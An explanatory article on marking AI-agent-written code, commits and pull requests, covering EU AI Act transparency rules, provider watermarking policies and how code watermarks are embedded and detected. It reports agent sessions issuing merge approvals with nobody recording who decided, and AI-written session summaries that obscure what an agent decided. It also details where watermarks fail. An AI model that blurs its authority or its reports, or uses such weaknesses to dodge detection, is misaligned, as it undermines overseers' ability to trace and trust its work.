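# Provenance marks on text written by AI agents in software pipelines

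## What text do agents write in a software pipeline, and what is a provenance mark?

Software teams now give whole tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that work over many steps using tools such as a shell (a window for typed commands), an editor or a code repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history). An agent works inside a software pipeline, the series of steps that takes a requested change through commit, review, tests and build to deployment, when the new version starts to serve users. The agent writes text at nearly every step, and sometimes nobody reads it until something breaks.

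A provenance mark is any sign, inside a text or attached to it, that records where the text came from. It may be a statistical pattern in the wording, a plain line naming an AI tool, or a signed record stored beside the file. Whether agent-written text should carry a mark, and which kind, depends a good deal on what the text is and what someone will later want to learn from it.

Agents draft many pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a shared copy of the code. In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the code-hosting site, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub counted 110 million agent-drafted pull requests that September.

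### One change, from request to deployment

In an invented example, a web service requests data from a database and stops waiting after 30 seconds. Somebody files an issue, a written request in the project's task list, reporting that pages hang when the database is slow, and assigns it to an agent. The agent finds the timeout in a settings file written in YAML, a plain-text format, and changes `timeout: 30` to `timeout: 3`. The tests pass because the test database replies in milliseconds, and the change goes live. That night a heavy job slows the real database, replies take longer than three seconds, and the service fails.

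The edit deletes one character, but the agent writes much more text to accompany it. GitHub's documentation says that when somebody assigns an issue to its Copilot coding agent, the agent starts a draft pull request, adds commits to it gradually and keeps a log of the main steps. It says the agent also writes the commit messages and the pull request description. A commit is a saved set of changes, and its message is a short note explaining them.

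Programs are the most consistent readers of code and configuration. A compiler or test suite reads the code at each build, and the service loads its settings each time it starts. Configuration is a small part of what agents change. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, counted YAML files in 3.25% of 711,923 file changes, and about a third of those files were settings for automated building and deployment. Builds succeeded about equally often whether or not the agent had changed such settings (75.6% against 74.9%). This is mild evidence that the agents' syntax is sound, but it has little bearing on the timeout, which is valid YAML and would pass any build that does not simulate a slow database.

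Much of the text that agents write gets no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10% only by people. Changes went unread before agents too, but agents now supply many more of them. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, averaged over projects, 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones were merged without human review.

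Agents now read the commit messages in a project's history to reconstruct recent work, as *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) points out. They also draft new messages from the diff, the line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions. If the message on the timeout commit gives a poor reason for the change, the next agent may well build on that reason.

"Log" covers two different texts. The first is the output of the running service, which prints entries from logging statements that an agent may have written into the code months earlier. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people across 81 open-source repositories. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the repositories, but where both added logging statements, agents added 30% more per thousand lines. People made 72.5% of the later repairs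 to agents' logging, mostly without mentioning them in review. A log entry may therefore contain an agent's wording, a colleague's correction and a number that the service filled in when it ran. The second text is the agent's trajectory, the ordered record of its actions during the task.

Agents also write messages to one another. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at a London fintech startup where the technical lead ran many agent sessions (continuous runs of an agent) in parallel. An orchestrator session kept the board of active work and ran the merges, another pre-reviewed colleagues' pull requests, and others each handled a feature or a data task. Any of them could start a subagent for a single step. Each session followed a written brief and left hand-off notes when it finished, and the sessions sent one another short messages while they worked. These briefs, notes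 and messages determined what went into the product but weren't part of it.

| Text | In the timeout case | Who or what reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Perhaps a new test for the three-second limit | Compiler and test suite; later agents; sometimes a reviewer |
| Configuration | `timeout: 3` | The service, at each start; sometimes a reviewer |
| Commit message | "Fail fast when the database hangs" | Engineers searching the history; agents starting a task |
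| Pull request description | The reason for the change and the tests run | A human reviewer, a review agent, or neither |
| Log entry | "No reply from database after 3 s" | Monitoring software; the engineer on call |
| Message to another agent | "Timeout changed, tests pass, ready to merge" | The receiving agent; a person who opens the transcript |

### Watermark, label, attestation

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability and draws one. Entropy measures how much choice the model has at that step. The usual formula, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while two tokens at 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits.

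A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text's word choices, or in the choice between equivalent forms of code, that someone with a secret key can detect. Typically the key influences which words the model picks as it writes, though some methods rewrite the finished text instead, for example by swapping synonyms. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks, which are added deliberately, from ordinary AI-text detection, which infers from the look of a text that a model probably wrote it. A watermark can also carry a payload, which is information beyond its presence, such as a number for the provider, the user or the session. A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly reports as marked.

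Watermarks that act on the choice of tokens often fade on short or low-entropy text, as Phan and colleagues note. The timeout edit is both, since it is a single short value and the task leaves the model few sensible options. The pull request description is a few paragraphs of ordinary English, so the model has far more token choices that can carry a watermark. Evidence that a watermark works on prose therefore applies much better to the description than to the YAML file.

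A label is a plain statement of AI involvement that anyone can read, write or delete. On commits it is usually a trailer, a structured line at the end of the message, such as "Signed-off-by:" followed by a name and address, the example given by Git, the version-control system beneath GitHub. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that coding agents add trailers such as "Generated by: Claude" and that users can switch off all such traces in the agent's configuration, so a missing label is weak evidence that no agent was involved. At the startup, 229 of 786 merged pull requests had an explicit agent marker, but Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from the technical lead's account, which agent sessions mostly operated. Saved transcripts supported this attribution in 330 of the 342 cases that could be checked. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026)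 sorted agents' pull requests for configuration that describes servers and networks into 27,842 "silent" and 10,779 "disclosed" ones.

An attestation is a digitally signed statement about an artefact (a file, a commit, a finished build). The statement identifies the artefact by its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the artefact's contents. Changing even one character produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. The signer computes the digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes.

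A bare signature on a file could mean "I wrote this" or "I tested this". An attestation makes the meaning explicit. SLSA is a set of industry guidelines against tampering with software, and its *Software attestations* describes a signed statement with a subject, which identifies the artefact, and a predicate, which holds the information about it. For the timeout commit, the subject would be the commit's hash, and the predicate might name the model, the session, the issue and the employee who assigned it. The signature establishes who made the statement but not whether it is true, and an agent that can access the signing key can sign a false one.

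Some formats look like attestations but lack a signature. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, defines a record that is kept alongside the code and lists the model, a link to the conversation and the lines the model produced, optionally with a hash of those lines. The record has no signature field, so it is only a detailed label unless a team adds its own signature. Anyone who can edit the record can alter the lines and recompute the hash to match.

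### What an audit log does instead

An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system did, kept so that others can check it later. It doesn't mark the text itself. In the timeout case, the log might show that a session opened the YAML file at 14:05, wrote a new version at 14:06 and requested a merge at 14:20. If someone copies the YAML file into another repository, nothing in the copy links it to those entries.

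A mark can supply the missing link between a commit and the log of the session that produced it. Copilot's commits name Copilot as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. They now also include a trailer, Agent-Logs-Url, with a link to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). This label is mainly useful for finding the log. It fails if somebody strips the trailer or if the log no longer exists when an investigator follows the link. The startup's coding tool deleted its transcripts after about 30 days.

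A log that software records as events happen also differs from an agent's account of its own work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that in a scientific software project, AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. The summaries were easier to read, which is presumably why a busy team would keep them and discard the original logs.

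### Four questions a mark might answer

People who ask where a text came from may want to know whether AI was involved, which model was used, which session produced the text and on whose authority, or whether the text has changed since. The table shows what each family can provide in principle, if applied properly.

| Question | Watermark | Label | Attestation | Audit log, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
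| Was AI involved? | Yes, in text with enough length and entropy | Yes, as declared | Yes, on the signer's word | Yes, once a reader has matched it to the text |
| Which model? | If the key or payload is specific to one model | Yes, as declared | Yes, on the signer's word | Yes, if the system recorded it |
| Which session, on whose authority? | At most a session or user number | Both, as declared | Both, on the signer's word | The session; authority only if somebody recorded the decision |
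| Has the text changed since? | No | No | Yes | Only if it stores the text or its hash |

Agent Trace allows AI involvement to be recorded as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", and much of a working codebase will be mixed after a few months. Finding a watermark or label is evidence of AI involvement, though its strength depends on how easily somebody could fake the mark. The absence of a mark doesn't rule out AI involvement, because the model may never have applied one, the text may be too short to hold one, or a user may have turned it off.

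Identifying the session that produced a text takes more information than detecting that AI wrote it. Giving each of September's 110 million agent-drafted pull requests its own number would take a 27-bit payload, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A long source file might have room to encode 27 bits in the model's choice of words, but a short setting like `timeout: 3` does not. A label or an attestation has no such limit, because the identifier is stored beside the text.

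Later edits affect watermarks and attestations differently. Designers want a watermark to survive editing, so finding one in a file doesn't show that the file is unchanged. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a common format for attestations, matches artefacts purely by hash, and any edit changes the hash. If a formatting tool adds one space to the YAML file, a signed statement about the old file no longer applies to the new one, although the timeout is still three seconds. An investigator would then have to search the repository's history for the version that matches.

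Authority is the hardest of these to record, and more cryptography does not help much. At the startup, agents had no accounts of their own. In the last weeks of the study, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from an automated dependency updater, and agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals. The lead had made some of these decisions and left others to the session. Nobody recorded which were which, and the transcripts could show only that a session issued the command. Manji proposes giving agents separate identities, reserving approval credentials for people, and recording each decision through a channel that the agent cannot use. A session number in a review is only the agent's own assertion unless a separate identity backs it.

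## Does the law require these marks, and what do AI providers do?

The European Union now requires AI companies to mark the text their systems generate, but the European Commission interprets the rule as excluding most of what agents write in a software pipeline, including code, configuration and messages between agents. Anthropic watermarks that text anyway, and OpenAI has announced a mark for at least part of it, so a repository may well contain watermarks that no law required.

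### Who has to mark text in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

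A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A company that only uses the system at work is a deployer, and Article 50(2) puts no duty on deployers, so a team that buys a coding agent doesn't have to mark what the agent commits. A team that builds its own agent on another company's model might have to, because an organisation that develops an AI system in-house and puts it into service for its own use can count as a provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Such a team may rely on the model maker's watermark, but it still has to show that the result complies.

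The Commission published these Guidelines on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and one of them could interpret an unclear case differently from the Commission.

### What the Commission leaves out, and why

According to point 67 of the Commission's Guidelines, Article 50(2) exists to help people tell AI-generated content from other content, so that they are harder to deceive or manipulate. The marking duty does not extend to content that people are not meant to perceive, interpret, verify or act on, because such content has little to do with that aim.

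Point 68 applies this to source code, which the Commission defines as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computing system will interpret, compile or execute. The Commission's list includes YAML and JSON configuration, SQL database queries and infrastructure-as-code (files that describe servers and networks). Comments in plain English are treated the same way as the code if they form an integral part of it. The one-character edit in the timeout example falls outside the duty for two reasons, because the Commission separately excludes short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

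Under point 63, providers must mark any text, images, audio or video that an agent's actions produce and people can perceive. This doesn't cover reasoning steps or actions that nobody is meant to see directly, such as web requests. Point 68 also excludes messages between agents if only machines receive them and no person sees them.

Point 87 exempts some internal business text if it meets three conditions: the output is strictly technical, only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer may see it, and nobody intends to share it outside the company. The last condition requires safeguards such as role-based access. The Commission gives internal documentation as an example. The exemption covers industrial and business-to-business systems, and the Commission expressly excludes public and consumer-facing ones. An in-house agent might therefore qualify, but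 a coding agent that anyone can subscribe to probably doesn't, even when a customer uses it in a private repository.

Deception is a minor worry in most pipelines, though. The engineer investigating the timeout failure needs to know which session changed the value and who authorised the change. Article 50(2) would not require that information even if it covered YAML, because it requires only a sign that AI was involved. The European Commission adds that providers need not record a full chain of a text's origin and later changes. The exclusion of code is therefore weak evidence about whether marks would help the people who maintain code.

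### The Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission (2025) published the first draft in December 2025. That draft treated software code as a specific type of AI-generated text and listed feasible ways of marking it among the open questions. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the final version, followed in June 2026 and does not mention software code in its rules for providers. About six weeks later, the Guidelines excluded code from scope. The Commission based that exclusion on the purpose of the duty, not on a finding that code cannot hold a watermark.

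The requirements for text covered by the duty depend on its format. Free-form text, a bare sequence of characters such as a chat reply, cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text inside a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file needs both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, which is close to an attestation. Text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark, because in many cases current techniques can't mark it with even basic reliability. Providers can also choose to keep a searchable record of what their systems wrote and compare disputed text with it, but this does not satisfy the Code by itself.

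### Texts on the border

The Commission's examples under Article 50(2) do not include commit messages or pull request descriptions. The table is an interpretation of how the Guidelines and the Code apply to these and related cases, and an authority or a court might disagree with it.

| Text | Does the duty probably apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in a source file | No | The comment has little to do with the code around it |
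| Commit message | Perhaps, but most are too short to need a watermark | An unusually long message |
| Pull request description | Yes, if it is long enough | Only agents receive it, or an in-house agent wrote it for colleagues |
| Public documentation | Yes | The agent only corrected the grammar or translated the text |
| Log entry from the running service | No | A model composed the entry while the service ran |
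| Agent's reasoning and tool commands | No | Little, on the Commission's wording |
| Agent's summary of its session | Yes, if it is long enough | Only agents receive it, or an in-house agent wrote it for colleagues |

Commit messages are the hardest to classify. A message explains code and sits in the same repository, so a provider could describe it as contextual information that belongs to the code. But Git stores it outside the source files, no compiler reads it, and its main readers have always been people. In practice, length usually decides the question, because a message like "Fail fast when the database hangs" is far shorter than 200 tokens.

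Pull request descriptions are longer, and an agent writes them for a reviewer. The Commission's test depends mostly on whom the text is meant for, so the duty would seem to apply even though many agent-written pull requests get no recorded review. If a team sends every description only to a review agent, the provider could argue that the descriptions are machine-to-machine communication. But the provider can hardly know who will read a description when the model is writing it, which is one reason to mark everything.

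Many projects generate their public reference documentation from comments in the source files. Those comments are exempt as part of the code. The tool that builds the pages is usually an ordinary program that rearranges existing text, so using it creates no new duty to mark the text. A sentence that an agent wrote could therefore appear on a public website unmarked without anybody breaking the rule.

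The logs of a running service are simpler to classify than an agent's trajectory, because an ordinary program writes the entries even if an agent wrote the logging statement in the source code. In the trajectory, the duty does not cover commands and reasoning. It probably does cover a closing summary for a human reader, since the Commission lists AI-generated summaries among the changes that need a mark. The summary would then carry a watermark, but the fuller record beneath it would not.

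A different paragraph, Article 50(1), covers visible notices. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission considers it obvious for coding assistants and code-review chatbots available only to professional developers. The exception applies less clearly to a review agent that answers anyone who opens a pull request on a public repository, including hobbyists.

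### What providers have done

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section of the Code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They differ a good deal in how they handle code and API output (text that other companies' programs request directly from a model).

Anthropic's policy is the broadest. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and commits the company to watermarking all the text they generate, worldwide. This includes code, as well as text from the API, from the coding agent Claude Code, and from supported Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Customers cannot turn the watermark off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out, whereas a user can delete a label from a commit message in seconds.

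Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason for the watermark. Compliance doesn't explain why Anthropic also marks text that the Guidelines exempt. It probably does so because it applies the watermark at the level of the model, whichever product the text comes from. A single reply may contain a function, a comment and a paragraph addressed to the user, and sorting them by legal category as the model writes would be awkward.

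Output from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if the caller changes the temperature, top_p or top_k settings. These settings control how randomly the model chooses its next token. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, while top_p and top_k discard unlikely ones. Developers who call a model from a script often lower the temperature to get more repeatable output, so this limitation matters more in pipelines than in chat. The other 13 models don't have it.

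Anthropic warns that a detected watermark indicates only that Claude may have processed the text, since people also use the model to proofread, translate or convert what others wrote. (Under the Guidelines, a translation needs no mark.) InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark contains no customer identity, prompt or conversation data, so an investigator can't use it to trace a suspicious commit to the session behind it.

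OpenAI adopted text watermarking later. Its customer guidance page, *EU AI Act*, lists watermarks for images and audio but none for text. OpenAI announced the change on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reported that the mark, named textGrain, would go into eligible output from ChatGPT and from Codex, the company's coding agent, for users in the EU. API customers anywhere can opt in. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, described the mark as covering code too, though "eligible" leaves room for exceptions. As of 6 November, Timewell (2026), a company blog, could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

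The difference between the providers' APIs affects what readers can conclude from a missing watermark. Long prose from an in-house agent running on a current Claude model should carry a mark, but prose from the same kind of agent running on an OpenAI model through the API carries one only if someone on the team asked for it.

Google has its own watermarking system, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents it as part of the company's existing work on transparency. InfoQ reports that Google has built SynthID into the production systems of its Gemini models. According to Information Age, Google applies it to most of its AI-generated text, which may or may not include code and API output. Information Age also reports that Claude's watermark is a version of the same system.

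Microsoft's and Mistral's practices are less clear. By signing the Code, they committed to mark longer free-form text, but not code, and they did not commit to a particular watermarking method. Microsoft can meet part of this commitment through Anthropic's watermark, which is already on output from supported Claude models on its Foundry cloud service, because the Code allows a provider to rely on marks that a model's maker applies.

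### Who can run the detector

Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply to use it. Selected enterprises can also apply if they must check their own Claude output to meet their duties under the Act. An ordinary software company that wants to know whether Claude wrote a faulty commit is in none of these groups. OpenAI is also offering detector access to researchers first.

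Bontcheva and colleagues allow such restrictions for free-form text because, they argue, its watermarks are less reliable and the results could mislead people. The restrictions are supposed to end once better detectors become standard. Figures for OpenAI's mark make this caution understandable. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. If those rates held for pull request descriptions of that length, the detector would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 unmarked descriptions and miss about one in five marked ones.

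A detector generally recognises only the watermark it was built for, which is a problem for a repository that holds text from several companies' models. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to offer a way round this, such as a shared detector or a public signpost in the text that indicates which detector to use. They must also let users download a detection result as a signed file with a hash of the text and a timestamp. An investigator could keep that file as evidence of the detector's result on a given day, but the result is still only a statistical judgement about who wrote the text.

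### Labelling rules elsewhere, and duties to keep records

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and require a hidden label in a file's metadata. They have no separate rule for source code, so it is uncertain whether they apply to it, and a plain source file has no metadata field for the label. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to code.

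Record-keeping duties come closer to what an investigator needs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and related provisions require companies to keep those logs for at least six months, far longer than the startup in Manji's study kept its transcripts. But "high-risk" refers to AI in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, or in regulated products such as medical devices, and writing software is not a listed use. If an agent writes code for a hiring system, Article 12 requires the hiring system to log its own operation, but not how the agent wrote the code. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

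The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products that contain software, applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also keep technical documentation and a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Each entry identifies a library and its version, but need not name the model or session that wrote any of it. Manufacturers still have a practical reason to know which of their agents changed what, because they have only days to tell the authorities about an exploited flaw.

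## How is a watermark put into code and detected there?

A program can put a watermark into code while the model is choosing its tokens, as Claude's watermark does, or it can rewrite the code afterwards. The first kind of method works on any text a model produces, but short code usually offers too few token choices to hold a detectable pattern. Rewriting leaves a much clearer pattern in Python files of about 40 lines or more, though some of the resulting code looks odd. Neither approach works well on a one-line change.

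### The green list

Many methods for marking code start from the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and five co-authors published in 2023. Lee, Hong and colleagues explain its steps in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023). Before the model writes a token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token (some versions use several) and feeds the result to a random number generator, which splits the model's vocabulary into green and red tokens. The same key and preceding token always give the same split, so anyone with the key can repeat it later. The colours change from one position to the next and look random to anyone without the key.

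The program then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. A language model gives each token a score, the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = e^(lᵢ) / Σ e^(lⱼ), where lᵢ is the logit of token i. The program adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token, which multiplies its probability relative to that of any red token by e^δ.

Suppose δ is 2 and the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, one green and one red. The nudge raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. If the model instead gives the red token 99% and the green one 1%, the nudge raises green only to about 7%. The pattern is therefore strong only where the model has a real choice. In code, the unlikely green token may be a bug, in which case the nudge raises the chance of a bug from 1% to about 7%.

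To check a text, the detector repeats the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody writing without the key will hit green about as often as its share of the vocabulary would suggest. The detector measures the surplus with a z-score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens counted and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance surplus or shortfall.

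In a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would give an average of 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. If 240 are green, z = 40/10 = 4. Only about one in 30,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold for z, and a higher one means fewer false positives but more missed watermarks. For long texts, a threshold of about 2.3 gives a false positive rate of 1%, and about 1.6 gives 5%.

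The score depends heavily on the text's length. If 60% of the tokens are green, as in this example, a 100-token text scores only 2 and a 57-token text scores about 1.5. The human-written solutions in the three main Python benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used average 57 tokens.

### A line of configuration

Now take a 20-token line in a configuration file. Suppose the file format and the task dictate 14 of the tokens, such as the name of the setting and the address of a server, and the model chooses the other six. If the nudge succeeds every time, all six will be green. About half of the 14 dictated tokens will also be green by chance.

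A detector that counts every token finds 13 green out of 20, so z = (13 − 10)/√5, or about 1.3. An unmarked line would have at least 13 green tokens about one time in eight. If the detector could count only the six free tokens, it would get z = (6 − 3)/√1.5, or about 2.4.

Even a z-score of 2.4 overstates the evidence, because the z-score is only a rough guide with so few tokens. Six tokens that each have an even chance of being green will all be green once in 64 tries, so a detector that accepted this line as marked would have a false positive rate of 1.6%. In a repository with 10,000 such lines and no watermark, it would flag about 156 of them. The edit from `timeout: 30` to `timeout: 3` provides even weaker evidence, since it has at most one free token. If that token is green, z is 1, and an unmarked edit has an even chance of the same result.

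### Which tokens to count

Lee and colleagues built SWEET (Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding) to leave out the tokens that dilute the count. At each step, SWEET calculates the entropy of the model's choice. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, SWEET splits the vocabulary and nudges the model as usual; otherwise it leaves the model alone. The detector repeats the entropy calculation and counts only the tokens above the threshold.

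Leaving tokens out gives the detector less text to use but raises the share of green tokens in it. In the configuration line, the count falls from 20 to 6 while the green share rises from 65% to 100%, a net gain for detection. But as Lee and colleagues raised the threshold, detection improved, peaked and then declined because too few tokens remained.

Six free tokens in 20 is plausible for program code. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) found that between 19% and 29% of the tokens in four sets of programs passed SWEET's threshold.

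SWEET's detector has to recompute the entropy, which requires the model and preferably the original prompt. An investigator looking at an old commit may have neither. Lee and colleagues tried generic prompts instead, such as the opening line of an empty Python function. Detection got worse but was still better than with the plain green list. They also used a smaller model from the same family to check a larger model's code, with little loss in detection performance. *Adaptive Code Watermarking Through Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a small trained companion model selects where to place the mark and detection needs only the code. A team that has kept the prompt has probably also kept the session's transcript, which is better evidence of who wrote the code than any z-score.

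Kim and colleagues object to the use of entropy itself. High entropy means the model's probability is spread over several tokens, but those tokens may do quite different things. At the start of a new line, for example, `if`, `for` and `return` may all be likely, and each would produce a different program. When they measured entropy in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, keywords such as these had the highest average entropy of any token type.

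Their figures for SWEET's actual choices are less dramatic. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems, 12.6% of the tokens that SWEET selected were syntax. Keywords made up only about 1% of all selected tokens. Most of the syntax tokens were spaces, line breaks and punctuation, though one missing colon can still stop a Python program from running.

Their alternative, STONE, uses the type of token to decide where to nudge the model. It first draws a provisional token from the model. If this is a keyword, whitespace, a type name, punctuation or an operator, STONE applies no nudge at that position. Otherwise it nudges the model towards green and draws again. The detector skips the same types and computes the z-score from the rest, mainly names, numbers, strings and the words in comments. The detector needs only the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), not the model or the prompt.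 It checked the HumanEval+ programs in 4.6 seconds, while SWEET took 34.7.

In a configuration line such as `timeout: 3`, STONE's rule treats the 3 as a safe place for a nudge because it is a number, even though it is the only part of the line that the task is about. SWEET would leave the 3 alone as long as the model gave that value a high probability. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), which covers Python, Java and Go, nudges syntax gently and names and literal values more strongly, so it would have the same problem as STONE with the timeout.

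### Detection by language and length

The first four rows of the table are from Lee and colleagues, who kept the false positive rate below 5% and allowed each method to lose roughly a tenth of the model's correct solutions. The last four are from Kim and colleagues, who report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked program scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

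| Code | Mean solution length (tokens) | Measure | Plain green list | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 57 | Share detected | 40.2% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| C++ functions | 100 | Share detected | 60.4% | 81.7% | Not tested |
| Java functions | 97 | Share detected | 51.8% | 45.7% | Not tested |
| Python classes (ClassEval) | 352 | Share detected | 84.0% | 92.0% | Not tested |
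| Short Python tasks (MBPP+) | 40 | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Python functions (HumanEval+) | 188 | AUROC | 0.523 | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| C++ functions | 223 | AUROC | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Java functions | 237 | AUROC | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.721 |

The lengths are comparable only within each study. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems, so the difference between 57 and 188 tokens must come mostly from counting tokens differently.

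Watermarks are easier to detect in longer code, other things being equal. When Lee and colleagues cut programs off at various lengths, SWEET separated marked from unmarked code perfectly beyond 70 tokens on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of Python problems. But the classes in the table are five times that length, and SWEET still missed 8% of them. A different model wrote the classes, and its predictions had such low entropy for most tokens that Lee and colleagues had to search among much lower entropy thresholds.

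Kim and colleagues got their best result on their shortest programs, but a stronger nudge probably explains much of the difference. They set δ to 1 for those programs and to 0.5 for the other three groups.

The effect of the programming language is also hard to isolate. SWEET detected 82% of the C++ solutions and 46% of the Java ones, though solutions in the two languages were almost equally long. With stronger settings it detected 88% of the Java solutions, but fewer of the programs worked. The detection rate for Java therefore depends a good deal on how large a drop in working programs the researchers were willing to accept.

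AUROC can also make a detector sound more useful than it is. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) reran STONE with a smaller model and a stronger nudge. They measured an AUROC of 0.869, but the detector caught only 42.8% of the marked programs at a 1% false positive rate and 60.4% at 5%. They were testing a rival to their own method, and this was not quite STONE as published because they had removed the step that spares syntax tokens during generation. The gap between the two measures is still a general problem, because an investigator who wants to accuse one commit needs to know the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

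These benchmarks contain only programs, with no configuration files, commit messages or log entries. Most of the programs solve small, self-contained exercises, whereas an agent usually works on an existing codebase.

### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

Claude's watermark works differently from the green list. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) distinguishes methods that change the model's probabilities, as the green list does, from methods that control only the random draw. Claude's watermark is based on SynthID-Text, a 2024 Google DeepMind method that normally controls only the draw but also has a stronger setting that behaves more like a green list. According to Anthropic, Claude's version changes only the source of the randomness.

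Without a watermark, a model picks the next token at random, weighted by probability. SynthID-Text instead uses a knockout tournament, which BLOPIG's blog post *Claude now watermarks its text* describes. The key and a few preceding tokens seed a random number generator, which assigns every token in the vocabulary one bit for each round. The program then draws many candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token enters many times, and pairs them off. In the first round, a candidate whose first bit is 1 beats one whose first bit is 0, and ties are broken at random. The second round uses the second bit, and so on until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token.

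Sebastian Raschka (2026) illustrates this with the words "The weather today is cold and", which the model might continue in four ways:

| Next word | Model's probability | Bits for rounds 1, 2, 3 | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1, 0, 1 | 72.5% | 82% |
| overcast | 30% | 0, 1, 0 | 13.5% | 8% |
| gloomy | 15% | 0, 0, 1 | 6.8% | 8% |
| cloudy | 5% | 1, 0, 0 | 7.3% | 2% |

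The last two columns are calculated using q, the combined probability of the words that have a 1 in the current round. When candidates meet in pairs, the round multiplies the probability of each of those words by 2 − q and the probability of every other word by 1 − q. In the first round q is 0.55, so the probability of "grey" rises to 0.50 × 1.45 = 72.5%.

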